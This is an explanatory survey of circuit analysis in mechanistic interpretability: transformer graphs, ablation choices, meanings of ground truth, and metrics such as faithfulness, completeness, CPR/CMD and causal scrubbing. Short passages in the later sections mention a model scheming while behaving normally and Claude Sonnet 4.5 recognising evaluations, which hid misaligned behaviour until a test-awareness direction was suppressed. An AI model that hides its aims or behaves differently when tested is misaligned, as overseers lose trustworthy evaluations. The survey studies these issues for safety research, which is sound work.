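# Comparing recovered circuits with a neural network's true data-flow

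## Circuits, data-flow and what "ground truth" can mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, using its internal values as well as its inputs and outputs. One of its main methods is circuit analysis, in which researchers pick a single behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, and look for the small part of the network that produces it, called a circuit. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) introduced the idea for image-recognition networks. Most later work has studied transformers, the architecture behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

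Anyone who has a neural network's weights (the numbers fixed by training) can record everything that happens inside it, change any of it, and run the network again. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that biology offers no such access. Neuroscientists, for example, can record from only a small fraction of the cells in a brain. Full access seems to make it possible to check a proposed circuit against the network's real computation. But the meaning of that comparison depends on what counts as the right answer, and researchers use "ground truth" to mean several different things.

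### A transformer drawn as a graph

A transformer takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a series of layers, and ends with a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Each layer holds several attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at a single position. These components share one running total, the residual stream. Each of them reads from the total and adds its own output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a sum:

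$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedded input, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is itself the sum of the outputs of all the heads in layer $k$. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that researchers mostly fold into the neighbouring weights.)

Because the total is a sum, we can separate it into its terms. The input to a head in the ninth layer is the embedding plus one term for each head and MLP in the first eight layers. The network's computational graph has a node for each component and an edge for each of these terms, so every node has an edge to every node in a later layer. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they do not feed each other, but they do feed the MLP that follows them.

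GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is the language model that circuit researchers have studied most. It has twelve layers with twelve heads each, and twelve MLP layers, for a total of 156 nodes. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges, of which 31,320 lead into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the final output. The total is so high because each head takes three separate inputs from the stream: a query and a key, which together determine the positions it copies from, and a value, which determines what it copies. With a single input per head, the same network would have 11,611 edges.

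So the graph is partly a matter of choice, because graphs with different nodes can compute the same function. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) list this choice as a separate step in the usual workflow. Researchers may use whole layers, heads or single neurons as nodes, or a separate node for each position in the text. The paper also notes that the running code has no separate connections between distant layers, since it keeps only the sum of the earlier layers' outputs.

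A circuit is a subset of the graph that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. A node-level circuit names components and keeps all their outgoing connections. An edge-level circuit names particular connections, so it can include some of a head's outgoing connections and leave out others. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task and tested them both ways. Keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components, instead of only the selected edges, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A feature-level circuit breaks the components into patterns of activity that each correspond to one concept. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers usually look for one component-level circuit for a whole set of prompts, but usually trace feature-level circuits on a single prompt.

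### The indirect object task and three ways to switch a part off

An English speaker completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced this task, indirect object identification, because a simple procedure solves it: collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Over more than 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, and the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

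To find the parts responsible, researchers need a second prompt that differs from the first only in the property under study. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave an apple to" has the same length and grammar as the first prompt, but no name occurs twice, so nothing favours Mary over John. Researchers call such a prompt a counterfactual or corrupted prompt. They call this one the ABC version because it has three different names.

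To test whether a particular head in the tenth layer matters, researchers run the network on the original prompt, overwrite that head's output, let the rest of the computation continue, and measure how much the preference for Mary drops. This kind of intervention is called ablation, and researchers disagree about what should replace the head's output.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. It is the easiest option, but zero is an arbitrary value. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, so removing that offset can disturb the network for reasons unrelated to names. They found the results of zero ablation noisy.

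Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. The average keeps what those prompts have in common and loses what differs between them. If a head outputs a name, the average still shows that it outputs a name, but not which one. The choice of reference prompts therefore determines what the ablation removes. In the original sentences some name always occurs twice, so averaging over them would have preserved that fact. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three different names, and did so separately for each sentence template so that every position kept its grammatical role.

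Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt, here the Sally sentence. The network therefore does produce every inserted value, whereas it may never produce an average. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) also notes that mean ablation inserts an average, while resampling over many prompts averages the effects of separate insertions. The two can give different results because later layers are not linear. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) mentions another variant, optimal ablation, which inserts whichever constant does the least damage to the network's predictions.

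The same operation can test a whole edge-level circuit at once. Hanna and colleagues first run the network on the Sally prompt and store the output $z'_u$ of every node $u$. Then they run it on the John prompt and assemble the input to each node $v$ edge by edge:

$$\text{input}(v) = \sum_{u \to v} \left[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right]$$

The switch $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. The term $z_u$ is node $u$'s output during this mixed run, which may differ from its normal output because some of its inputs came from the Sally prompt. The network behaves as it does on the John prompt when the circuit contains all edges, and as it does on the Sally prompt when the circuit contains none. If a small set of edges is enough to keep the preference for Mary roughly at its normal strength, researchers call the circuit faithful.

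The choice of counterfactual affects which parts of a circuit an experiment can expose. GPT-2 small processes text from left to right, so nothing it computes at the words before "Sally" can depend on that name. The signals at those positions are identical in both runs, so exchanging them changes nothing. The Sally prompt can therefore expose the parts that detect the repeated name and use that information, but not the parts that recognise the word "Mary" at its own position. Wang and colleagues replaced all three names with fresh ones, which can expose those parts as well. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) conclude more generally, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, that the ablation helps to define the task the circuit has to perform. They compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found no two alike.

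All of these interventions can also put the network into states that may never arise on an ordinary prompt. After a resample ablation, for example, part of the network is in the state that belongs to Sally and the rest is in the state that belongs to John. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that a wide range of methods produce such unusual states. Some are harmless, but others activate pathways that are dormant in normal operation, which can make a wrong hypothesis look right. Ablation results describe the altered network, so any conclusion about the unaltered one is an inference.

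### Features and superposition

Heads and MLP layers are convenient nodes because the architecture already defines them, but each may do more than one job. Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not naturally decompose into these components. Single neurons are often no better, because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature, roughly as Barez and colleagues define it, is a structure, usually a direction, in the space of activations (the values the network computes during a run) that tracks one concept and influences related behaviour.

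The usual explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activation vector as $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$, where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its direction. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so it has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions. If it stores more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and a readout of one feature then picks up traces of others. Superposition works when features are sparse, because overlapping features are then seldom active together and a nonlinear readout can suppress the remaining interference. In the smallest case, two features share one dimension. As they become rarer, a simple threshold readout recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear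 readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

A trained network's features aren't known in advance, so researchers estimate them, often with sparse autoencoders. These auxiliary networks learn a large dictionary of directions and reconstruct each activation from a few of them. The nodes of a feature-level circuit are therefore already estimates before researchers add edges between them.

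### Three meanings of ground truth

In the widest sense, the ground truth about a network is its complete computation: the weights, every activation on a given input, and the effect of changing any of them. Its true data-flow consists of the signals that pass between its parts when it runs unaltered, together with their causal effects. None of this information is uncertain, but there is a lot of it. On the fourteen tokens of the Mary and John sentence, the 156 components of GPT-2 small write about 1.7 million numbers into the residual stream, and with 117 million weights the model is tiny by current standards. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat the computational graph as the full causal account of how an input becomes an output, but say that researchers often do not want it as their final account because it is too large to interpret directly.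 Hanna and colleagues use the phrase in this sense when they call the measured effect of patching each edge "the ground truth" for their faster approximation. They also caution that scoring edges one at a time, even exactly, may not lead to the best circuit.

Other researchers use "ground truth" to mean a known circuit, one that somebody deliberately put into a network. A programmer can compile an algorithm into transformer weights, or train a network so that its parts take on roles assigned beforehand. For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model to perform the indirect object task through a prescribed circuit. Because they know which edges belong to it, they can count the hits and misses of any discovery method (an algorithm that proposes circuits). They can't do this for the ordinary models in the benchmark. In particular, they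 say that completeness, the degree to which a circuit includes everything that contributes to the behaviour, can't be tractably computed without knowing the true set of components. The weakness of using a known circuit is that a network that learned the task in the ordinary way may look quite different inside.

Comparisons on ordinary models often rely on a reference circuit that was worked out by hand and later adopted as a standard. The best-known example is the set of 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues found for the indirect object task. Conmy and colleagues used such circuits as ground truth, counting an edge as correct if the earlier researchers had included it, but described their measures as imperfect. Their caution was justified. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit fails the hardest of their own tests, and they did not investigate the MLP layers in detail, although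 GPT-2 small cannot do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are removed. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examined hand-found circuits on inputs where the full model answers wrongly. The circuits preserved most of the correct behaviour but accounted poorly for the errors. A circuit that gives the right name where the network gives the wrong one describes the task better than it describes the network. When an algorithm disagrees with a reference circuit, therefore, either one may be wrong.

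The complete computation is the only one of these standards that is available for every network and cannot be wrong, but it does not include a summary. Elhage and colleagues compare their work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The comparison is apt because a compiled program determines exactly what the machine will do, yet many different source texts could have produced it. Elhage and colleagues also observe that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so the stream's coordinates do not show which directions are meaningful. The edges of GPT-2 small have $2^{32491}$ different subsets. A researcher can measure what happens when every edge outside a given subset receives substitute values, but these measurements do not determine how small a circuit should be, how closely it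 must match the full network, or which prompts should count.

There may also be no single candidate that stands out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could enumerate every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and that a single circuit could admit several interpretations. Anyone with the weights can quickly test whether cutting a given edge, on a given prompt and with a given replacement value, weakens the preference for Mary. But people have to choose criteria before they can use these measurements to judge whether a given set of edges is how the network picks the name.

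## Why many researchers treat circuits as the goal that can be checked

Researchers were looking for ways to evaluate interpretability work before they studied circuits in language models. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues described two proposals that were common in 2020: scoring interpretability methods on a benchmark and running user studies. They suggested using the standard of natural science instead, by making a factual claim about a particular network and then looking for evidence that it is false. They thought such claims were hard to make about a whole network but manageable for a small piece of one. They argued that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited.

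Many researchers still defend circuit analysis because they can observe and alter every part of a network, which lets them measure the consequences of a claim about a circuit and so expose false claims. They often contrast this with a claim such as "this feature means deception", which seems to rest on somebody's opinion about what a pattern of activity stands for.

### From access to predictions

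Researchers have full access to a neural network and can measure it exactly and repeat experiments on it perfectly, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They compare these researchers to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will.

Access leads to predictions only if the claim is specific enough. The main example in *Zoom In* is a group of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. These neurons respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. *Zoom In* gives seven arguments that they are curve detectors. Four concern the neurons' responses. For example, when the researchers rotate an image that excites one neuron, that neuron gradually stops firing and the neuron for the next orientation starts.

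The other three arguments concern the circuit. First, a five-by-five grid of weights connects a simpler, earlier curve detector to a later one, and the strong positive weights in this grid trace out a curve. Second, the neurons that take input from the curve detectors would need information about curves, as detectors for circles and spirals do. Third, the researchers set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and the result behaved much like the original. This test is the most demanding, because a mistaken account would probably have produced a detector that behaved differently.

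Deleting part of a network also tests an account of what that part does. When researchers removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, for instance, the network misclassified animals facing right.

Even the curve detectors are not fully understood. Olah and colleagues did not know what many of the smaller weights were for, and they could not exclude a rare second kind of image that also excites the neurons. The example also works so well because each neuron has one main meaning. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 different connections that nobody can examine separately. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) therefore describes current research as laying a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, with superposition as the challenge to resolve.

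### What a failed prediction rules out

Suppose a researcher claims that a certain set of edges preserves 90 percent of GPT-2 small's preference for "Mary" when every other edge carries its value from the Sally prompt. If someone else runs the experiment and gets 40 percent, the claim is false as stated, whatever anyone thinks about names or grammar. A vaguer claim, such as "these edges matter for choosing names", would have been consistent with either result. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that intuition helps to find the important questions, but that answering them takes strong hypotheses that, like the 90 percent claim, could turn out false.

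When a prediction fails, however, researchers can't always tell why. They might have chosen the wrong edges, or the right edges with unsuitable replacement values. Networks also sometimes self-repair, meaning that when researchers disable one component, later components change their output in a way that makes up for the loss. A head that contributes to the output of the unaltered network can therefore look unimportant when researchers remove it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, lists self-repair among the obstacles to complete reverse-engineering, because it prevents researchers from getting clean information from causal interventions.

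Researchers usually define a good circuit as one that is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. A circuit is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour with everything else ablated. Barez and colleagues write that strict necessity and sufficiency are often hard to achieve because many behaviours depend on several redundant pathways. If a backup pathway takes over when the circuit is removed, a circuit that correctly describes normal operation will fail the necessity test. Researchers can add the backup to the circuit and test again, but the result then describes what the network does after damage as well as what it normally does.

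### Checking a feature and checking a circuit

Claims about features can also fail a test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three conditions that a pattern of activity must meet before it counts as representing something. Applied to a supposed deception feature, they would work as follows:

- **Information:** a classifier that sees only this activity can tell deceptive texts from honest ones.
- **Use:** removing the information makes the network worse at tasks that depend on recognising deception.
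- **Misrepresentation:** copying the activity from a deceptive text into a run on an honest one makes the network more likely to treat the honest text as deceptive.

Researchers have tested real features in a similar way. Google DeepMind cites the claim that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request. If this is true, removing the direction should make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) describes another test. Researchers write down an explanation of when a feature is active, replace its real activity with the activity that the explanation predicts, and see whether the model gets worse.

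The contrast between testable circuits and subjective features is too simple, because interventions can also establish that a feature's direction has certain effects. The name people give the feature is still a matter of judgement. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark made of such admissions but would miss strategic deception. Whether "deception" is the right name for a direction therefore depends partly on which texts people chose as examples. Barez and colleagues add that a direction that steers refusal may be only one of several structures through which the model represents refusal.

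A bare circuit avoids this problem because it is only a list of edges. Researchers can measure what happens when the other edges are ablated without deciding what any head means. But the list of edges, which is the easiest part of a circuit claim to check, explains very little about the network. To explain more, researchers add labels, such as saying that one head detects the repeated name and another copies the remaining one. These labels need the same kinds of tests as a feature does. In a feature-level circuit, every node has a label from the start.

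Researchers can at least measure whether the labels help. Barez and colleagues propose asking people to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, with and without the explanation, and comparing their accuracy. They keep this separate from the causal tests because an explanation can be persuasive without being faithful to the network.

### Causal localisation and explanatory faithfulness

The emphasis on intervention grew out of dissatisfaction with an earlier method. In the late 2010s many researchers trained probing classifiers, which try to read a property such as a word's part of speech from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. In their history of causal interpretability, Mueller and colleagues credit a 2020 method with popularising a different approach, which gives each neuron or attention head a score for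 its causal importance. The basic quantity is the indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2))$$

Here $m$ is a measure of the output on input $x$, such as Mary's lead over John, and $z_1$ is the component's normal value. The term $\mathrm{do}(z = z_2)$ means the researcher sets the component to another value, $z_2$. If replacing a head's output lowers Mary's lead from 3.5 to 2.5, that head's indirect effect is 1.

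Mueller and colleagues call tracing behaviours to specific components foundational to current mechanistic interpretability, though they do not claim that all work in the field does this. In research on causality, a mechanism is a causal chain from a cause to an effect, but they note that mechanistic interpretability does not enforce this definition. For instance, they classify sparse autoencoders as correlational and circuit discovery as causal. On their account, circuit discovery is therefore one of the areas where the field meets the stricter definition.

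Ayonrinde and Jaburi are stricter, counting an explanation as mechanistic only if it meets four conditions. It must concern the network itself, not the software around it, and refer to things that really exist inside the network. It must also give a continuous causal chain from input to output and be falsifiable. This makes falsifiability part of the field's definition and a standard for circuits, but it does not show that any published circuit meets that standard.

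Explanatory faithfulness is a stricter goal than behavioural faithfulness, which only requires an explanation's final output to agree with the network's. An explanation $E$ goes through intermediate states $s_1, s_2, \ldots$, and the network $M$ goes through activations $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, one per layer. $E$ is explanatorily faithful to $M$ on a set of inputs to the extent that each $s_i$ closely matches the corresponding $x_i$.

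Suppose that in every test sentence for the indirect object task, the repeated name is the one mentioned second, as it is in the Mary and John sentence. Then "output the name that occurs once" and "output the first name" always give the same answer. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations by behavioural faithfulness, but they can by explanatory faithfulness if they can find out whether the network keeps track of which name has been repeated.

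That proviso is hard to meet because the explanation's intermediate state is something like "John is repeated", while the network's is a vector of 768 numbers at each position. Comparing them requires a rule for translating one into the other and a standard for how closely they must match, and the definition includes neither. A complete copy of the network would also satisfy the definition trivially. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address this by requiring an explanation to compress the network's behaviour in a way that helps people understand it. They accept that the right amount of compression depends on the purpose. Someone who needs guarantees about a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly.

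### Whether access to every weight is enough

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also state the most obvious objection to the argument from access, which is that researchers know every arithmetic detail of a network and still do not understand it. If complete knowledge of the weights has not produced an explanation, it is fair to ask how that knowledge could be used to check one.

Many researchers treat circuits as the goal that can be checked because checking a proposed circuit requires less than discovering one. If someone claims that a routine in a compiled program returns the largest number in a list, a single list for which it returns a different number refutes the claim. The person who finds that list doesn't need the source code or a better theory of the routine. A circuit claim can be tested the same way if its author specifies the edges, the prompts, the replacement values and the result that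 would count as failure. Anyone with access to the weights can then run the test.

Passing the test is less conclusive, because a thousand correct answers from the routine do not prove that the next one will be correct, and different circuits can pass the same test, as Méloux and colleagues showed with small networks. One commenter on Gao's essay goes further, arguing that to be certain of any answer about a model, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in it that could invalidate the answer, and that a model contains too much detail for that. Olah and colleagues observe that for small enough circuits, questions about behaviour become questions of mathematical reasoning, so proof may replace sampling. But a statement about such a small circuit covers very little of what the model does.

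Precise claims about circuits therefore have a real advantage over plausible stories about a model, because anyone with the weights can test them and show when they are wrong. But claims that survive testing may still be false, or people may be unable to understand them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss the possibility that networks use "alien concepts", which affect the output but no human can grasp. They conjecture that few or none of these are important, but offer no argument for this. If they are wrong, a circuit could pass every causal test and still be impossible for people to understand.

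### The ambitious and the pragmatic positions

Researchers who accept all of this still disagree about whether finding complete circuits is worth the effort. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, defends the ambitious goal of understanding networks fully. Gao's first reason is that several hypotheses about a model can predict the same behaviour. For example, a model that is scheming, or hiding its real aims, may behave just like one that is not. Gao compares studying behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a proper debugger. The second reason is that future AI systems will probably differ from current ones, and people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

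Gao also argues that ambitious work is easy to measure. Researchers can use causal scrubbing to test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient. This method replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. Gao sees rapid progress by this kind of measure. The 26 heads of the 2022 circuit for indirect objects have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in all. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although it did so in models specially trained to have sparse connections. The essay concedes that every existing technique still scores exactly zero on the strongest available metrics, so no circuit has yet passed the strictest version of the test that makes circuits attractive. Gao takes the zero scores to mean that there is plenty of room to improve.

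The team at Google DeepMind once shared the ambitious goal but no longer treats it as its main aim. It now chooses problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI and judges its work by results on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. The team changed course partly because progress was disappointing and partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders in 2024, when it spent months improving how accurately they reconstructed activations without learning whether they were useful. It learned more from tests on concrete tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

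The two sides agree more about testing than their labels suggest. Google DeepMind accepts a mechanistic claim that correctly predicts the outcome of an intervention as a valid proxy task. It does not say that ambitious work should stop, but it wants that work judged by how much it helps with tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects that this standard rewards whatever beats simpler methods on a metric, whether or not it produces understanding. Neither side has a fixed endpoint, because Gao admits that full understanding has no watertight definition, and proxy tasks change as models do. Barez and colleagues treat the two positions as separate research programmes with different goals and say that neither is preferable in every case.

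The pragmatic side's favourite example comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour was 0 percent, because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without having a circuit for the behaviour. This is strong evidence that partial understanding can be useful. But Google DeepMind says a core difficulty in this kind of work is making sure that a change in behaviour comes from suppressing the awareness, not from a side effect of the intervention. To settle that, researchers need to know what else in the model depends on the direction they removed, which is a question about its circuits.

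## How to score a recovered circuit

Researchers can compute a structural score by comparing the edges that a discovery method selected with a list of the edges that belong in the circuit. Without such a list, they can compute a functional score by ablating everything outside the proposed circuit and comparing the network's behaviour before and after. A circuit can do well on one score and badly on the other. Stricter tests also check the labels that people attach to a circuit's parts.

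### Comparing lists of edges

Suppose a network has eight edges, and the three that belong to a known circuit are labeled true. A discovery method scores every edge, and the labels from highest score to lowest are true, false, true, false, true, false, false, false. Precision is the share of selected edges that are true, and recall is the share of true edges that are selected. If researchers set the cutoff after the top three edges, they select two true edges and one false one, so precision and recall are both 2/3. Keeping the top five would raise recall to 1 but lower precision to 3/5.

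A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate (the share of false edges that the method selected) at every cutoff. As the cutoff moves down the list, the curve rises by 1/3 at each true edge and moves right by 1/5 at each false one. The area under the curve (AUROC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen true edge has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. The example has 3 × 5 = 15 such pairs. The first true edge ranks above all five false edges, the second above four and the third above three, so the AUROC is 12/15, or 0.80. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

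AUROC doesn't depend on a cutoff, so it is convenient for comparing methods. Mueller and colleagues report it in their MIB benchmark for the model they trained to contain a known circuit. But because true edges are usually rare, AUROC can be high even when most of the selected edges are false. Suppose 100 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges are true, and a method finds 95 percent of them at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. Its AUROC is at least 0.90, but it selects 95 true edges and about 1,620 false ones, so its precision is about 5.5 percent. To reach 50 percent precision with the same recall, it would need a false-positive rate below 0.3 percent.

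Structural scores also count every edge equally. If the three true edges in the small example form a chain from input to output, a circuit with only two of them can't carry information from one end to the other, but its recall is still 2/3. The scores are also only as accurate as the list of true edges, so a method can lose points for finding a real edge that a hand-found reference circuit lacks.

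### Comparing behaviour

The most common functional score is faithfulness. For a circuit $C$ in a network $N$, Mueller and colleagues define it as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is again a measure of the output, such as Mary's lead over John, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. Suppose the average lead is 3.5 in the full network, 0.5 in the fully ablated one and 2.9 in the circuit. Then $f$ is $(2.9 - 0.5)/(3.5 - 0.5)$, or 0.8. If the lead in the fully ablated network were 2.5 instead, $f$ would be $(2.9 - 2.5)/(3.5 - 2.5)$, or 0.4.

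Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure with no such baseline. They took the difference between the average lead in the full network, $F(M)$, and in the circuit, $F(C)$. The full network's average lead was 3.56 and the difference was 0.46, so their 26 heads kept 87 percent of the lead.

Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some components weaken the behaviour. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that lower Mary's lead, and speculated that these heads make the network's predictions less confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong. If a circuit leaves these heads out, they are ablated, and the lead can rise above its normal value. With a lead of 4.1 in the example above, $f$ would be 1.2. Such a circuit produces the behaviour more strongly than the network does, so it describes the network less accurately than a circuit with an $f$ of 1.

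One response is to count any $f$ above 1 as 1, as *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) does for circuits in image-processing transformers. This prevents an excess at one circuit size from offsetting a shortfall at another. It also gives a circuit with an $f$ of 1.2 the same score as a perfect one.

Averaging over prompts can hide larger errors. Suppose the full network gives Mary a lead of 3.5 on each of two sentences, while a circuit gives leads of 7.5 and −0.5. Both averages are 3.5, so $f$ is 1, although the circuit scores John higher on the second sentence. Averaging the absolute difference between the two leads on each sentence would give 4.0 rather than 0. An average also gives little weight to the few sentences on which GPT-2 small scores the wrong name higher, so a circuit that never reproduces these errors can still closely match the model's average.

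### Missing parts and surplus parts

A faithful circuit may still leave out much of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a network that runs two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and gives the right answer if either of them does. $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful but omits half of what the network uses. Self-repair caused a similar problem in GPT-2 small. When the researchers disabled all the heads that normally copy Mary's name to the output, backup heads took over and the lead fell by only 5 percent.

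Their test of completeness therefore removes the same parts $K$ from both the circuit and the full network, and compares what is left:

$$\text{incompleteness} = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

The difference should be small for every $K$ inside the circuit. In the imaginary network, removing $C_1$ leaves the proposed circuit empty, but the full network still succeeds using $C_2$, so the difference is large.

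A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads with the same role, and found only small differences. They then searched for bad cases by adding one head to $K$ at a time, always choosing the one that increased the difference most. This produced a difference of 3.09, almost as large as the network's entire lead. They also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the two heads that lower Mary's lead. Its average lead was within 0.1 of the full network's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. However, even removing random subsets showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

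The work on image transformers uses "completeness" to mean a single measurement, the faithfulness of the network after researchers remove the circuit. A low value means the circuit was necessary. This takes much less compute than searching through subsets, but it can't show that nothing is missing from the circuit. If all the relevant information passes through one edge, removing that edge alone destroys the behaviour, so a circuit with only that edge would get the best possible score.

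Minimality is the opposite requirement, that a circuit should contain nothing it could do without. Simply removing each part in turn isn't enough to test it. If a circuit contains both $C_1$ and $C_2$, removing a piece of $C_1$ changes nothing, because $C_2$ takes over. Wang and colleagues therefore allow researchers to remove some other parts $K$ first, and then measure the effect of removing the part $v$ as well:

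$$\text{minimality of } v = |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

With a suitable $K$ for each head, all 26 had an effect of at least 1 percent of the original lead. This standard is lenient because a head passes if it matters after any one set of removals, however unusual. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns minimality and other requirements into statistical tests and applies them to published circuits. For two of these circuits, removing 20 percent of the edges made little difference to how well the circuit approximated the model.

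### Scoring a method at many circuit sizes

A discovery method that ranks edges can produce a circuit of any size, and its faithfulness depends on the cutoff. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them, and compute two areas. To compare circuits made of different kinds of parts, they count a whole node as all of its outgoing edges, and part of a node as the matching fraction of those edges. If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are

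$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A higher CPR is better, while the best CMD is 0. Suppose researchers test two methods at 10, 50 and 100 percent of the edges. Method A's circuits have faithfulness 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0, and method B's have 1.0, 1.4 and 1.0. Joining the points with straight lines gives A a CPR of 0.86 and a CMD of 0.04 over this range, while B gets 1.08 and 0.18. B has the better CPR because its circuits include parts that promote the behaviour and leave out parts that restrain it, but A has the better CMD because its circuits behave more like the network. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding what promotes a behaviour, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including the parts that work against the behaviour.

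Both areas give little weight to small circuits. Half of the range of $k$ lies between 50 and 100 percent of the edges, while circuits with under 1 percent of the edges, the easiest to read, cover less than a hundredth of it. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at the first nine sizes would still get a CMD of 0.75, because the straight line from the ninth size to the full network counts as partial success. The benchmark's random circuits score about the same.

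### Causal scrubbing

Swapping the labels on a circuit's heads would not change any of the scores so far. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise by writing an ordinary circuit test as a model with only three variables: the input, the output and a switch for whether the other connections are cut. None of these variables represents the circuit's intermediate steps. Some researchers therefore test an explanation of those steps as well as a set of edges.

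Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and others introduced in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), tests a recovered circuit by replacing signals both inside and outside it. An ordinary faithfulness test replaces only the signals outside.

In the post's main example, a network receives three numbers. According to the explanation, component A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B computes whether the second is, D computes whether at least one of them is, and C is irrelevant. A should therefore give the same answer on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so researchers can copy its activation from the second run into the first. They can replace C's activation with its value on any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output, choosing a new random input for each component from those that the explanation treats as equivalent. A single run can therefore combine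 signals from many inputs, up to 51 in one experiment.

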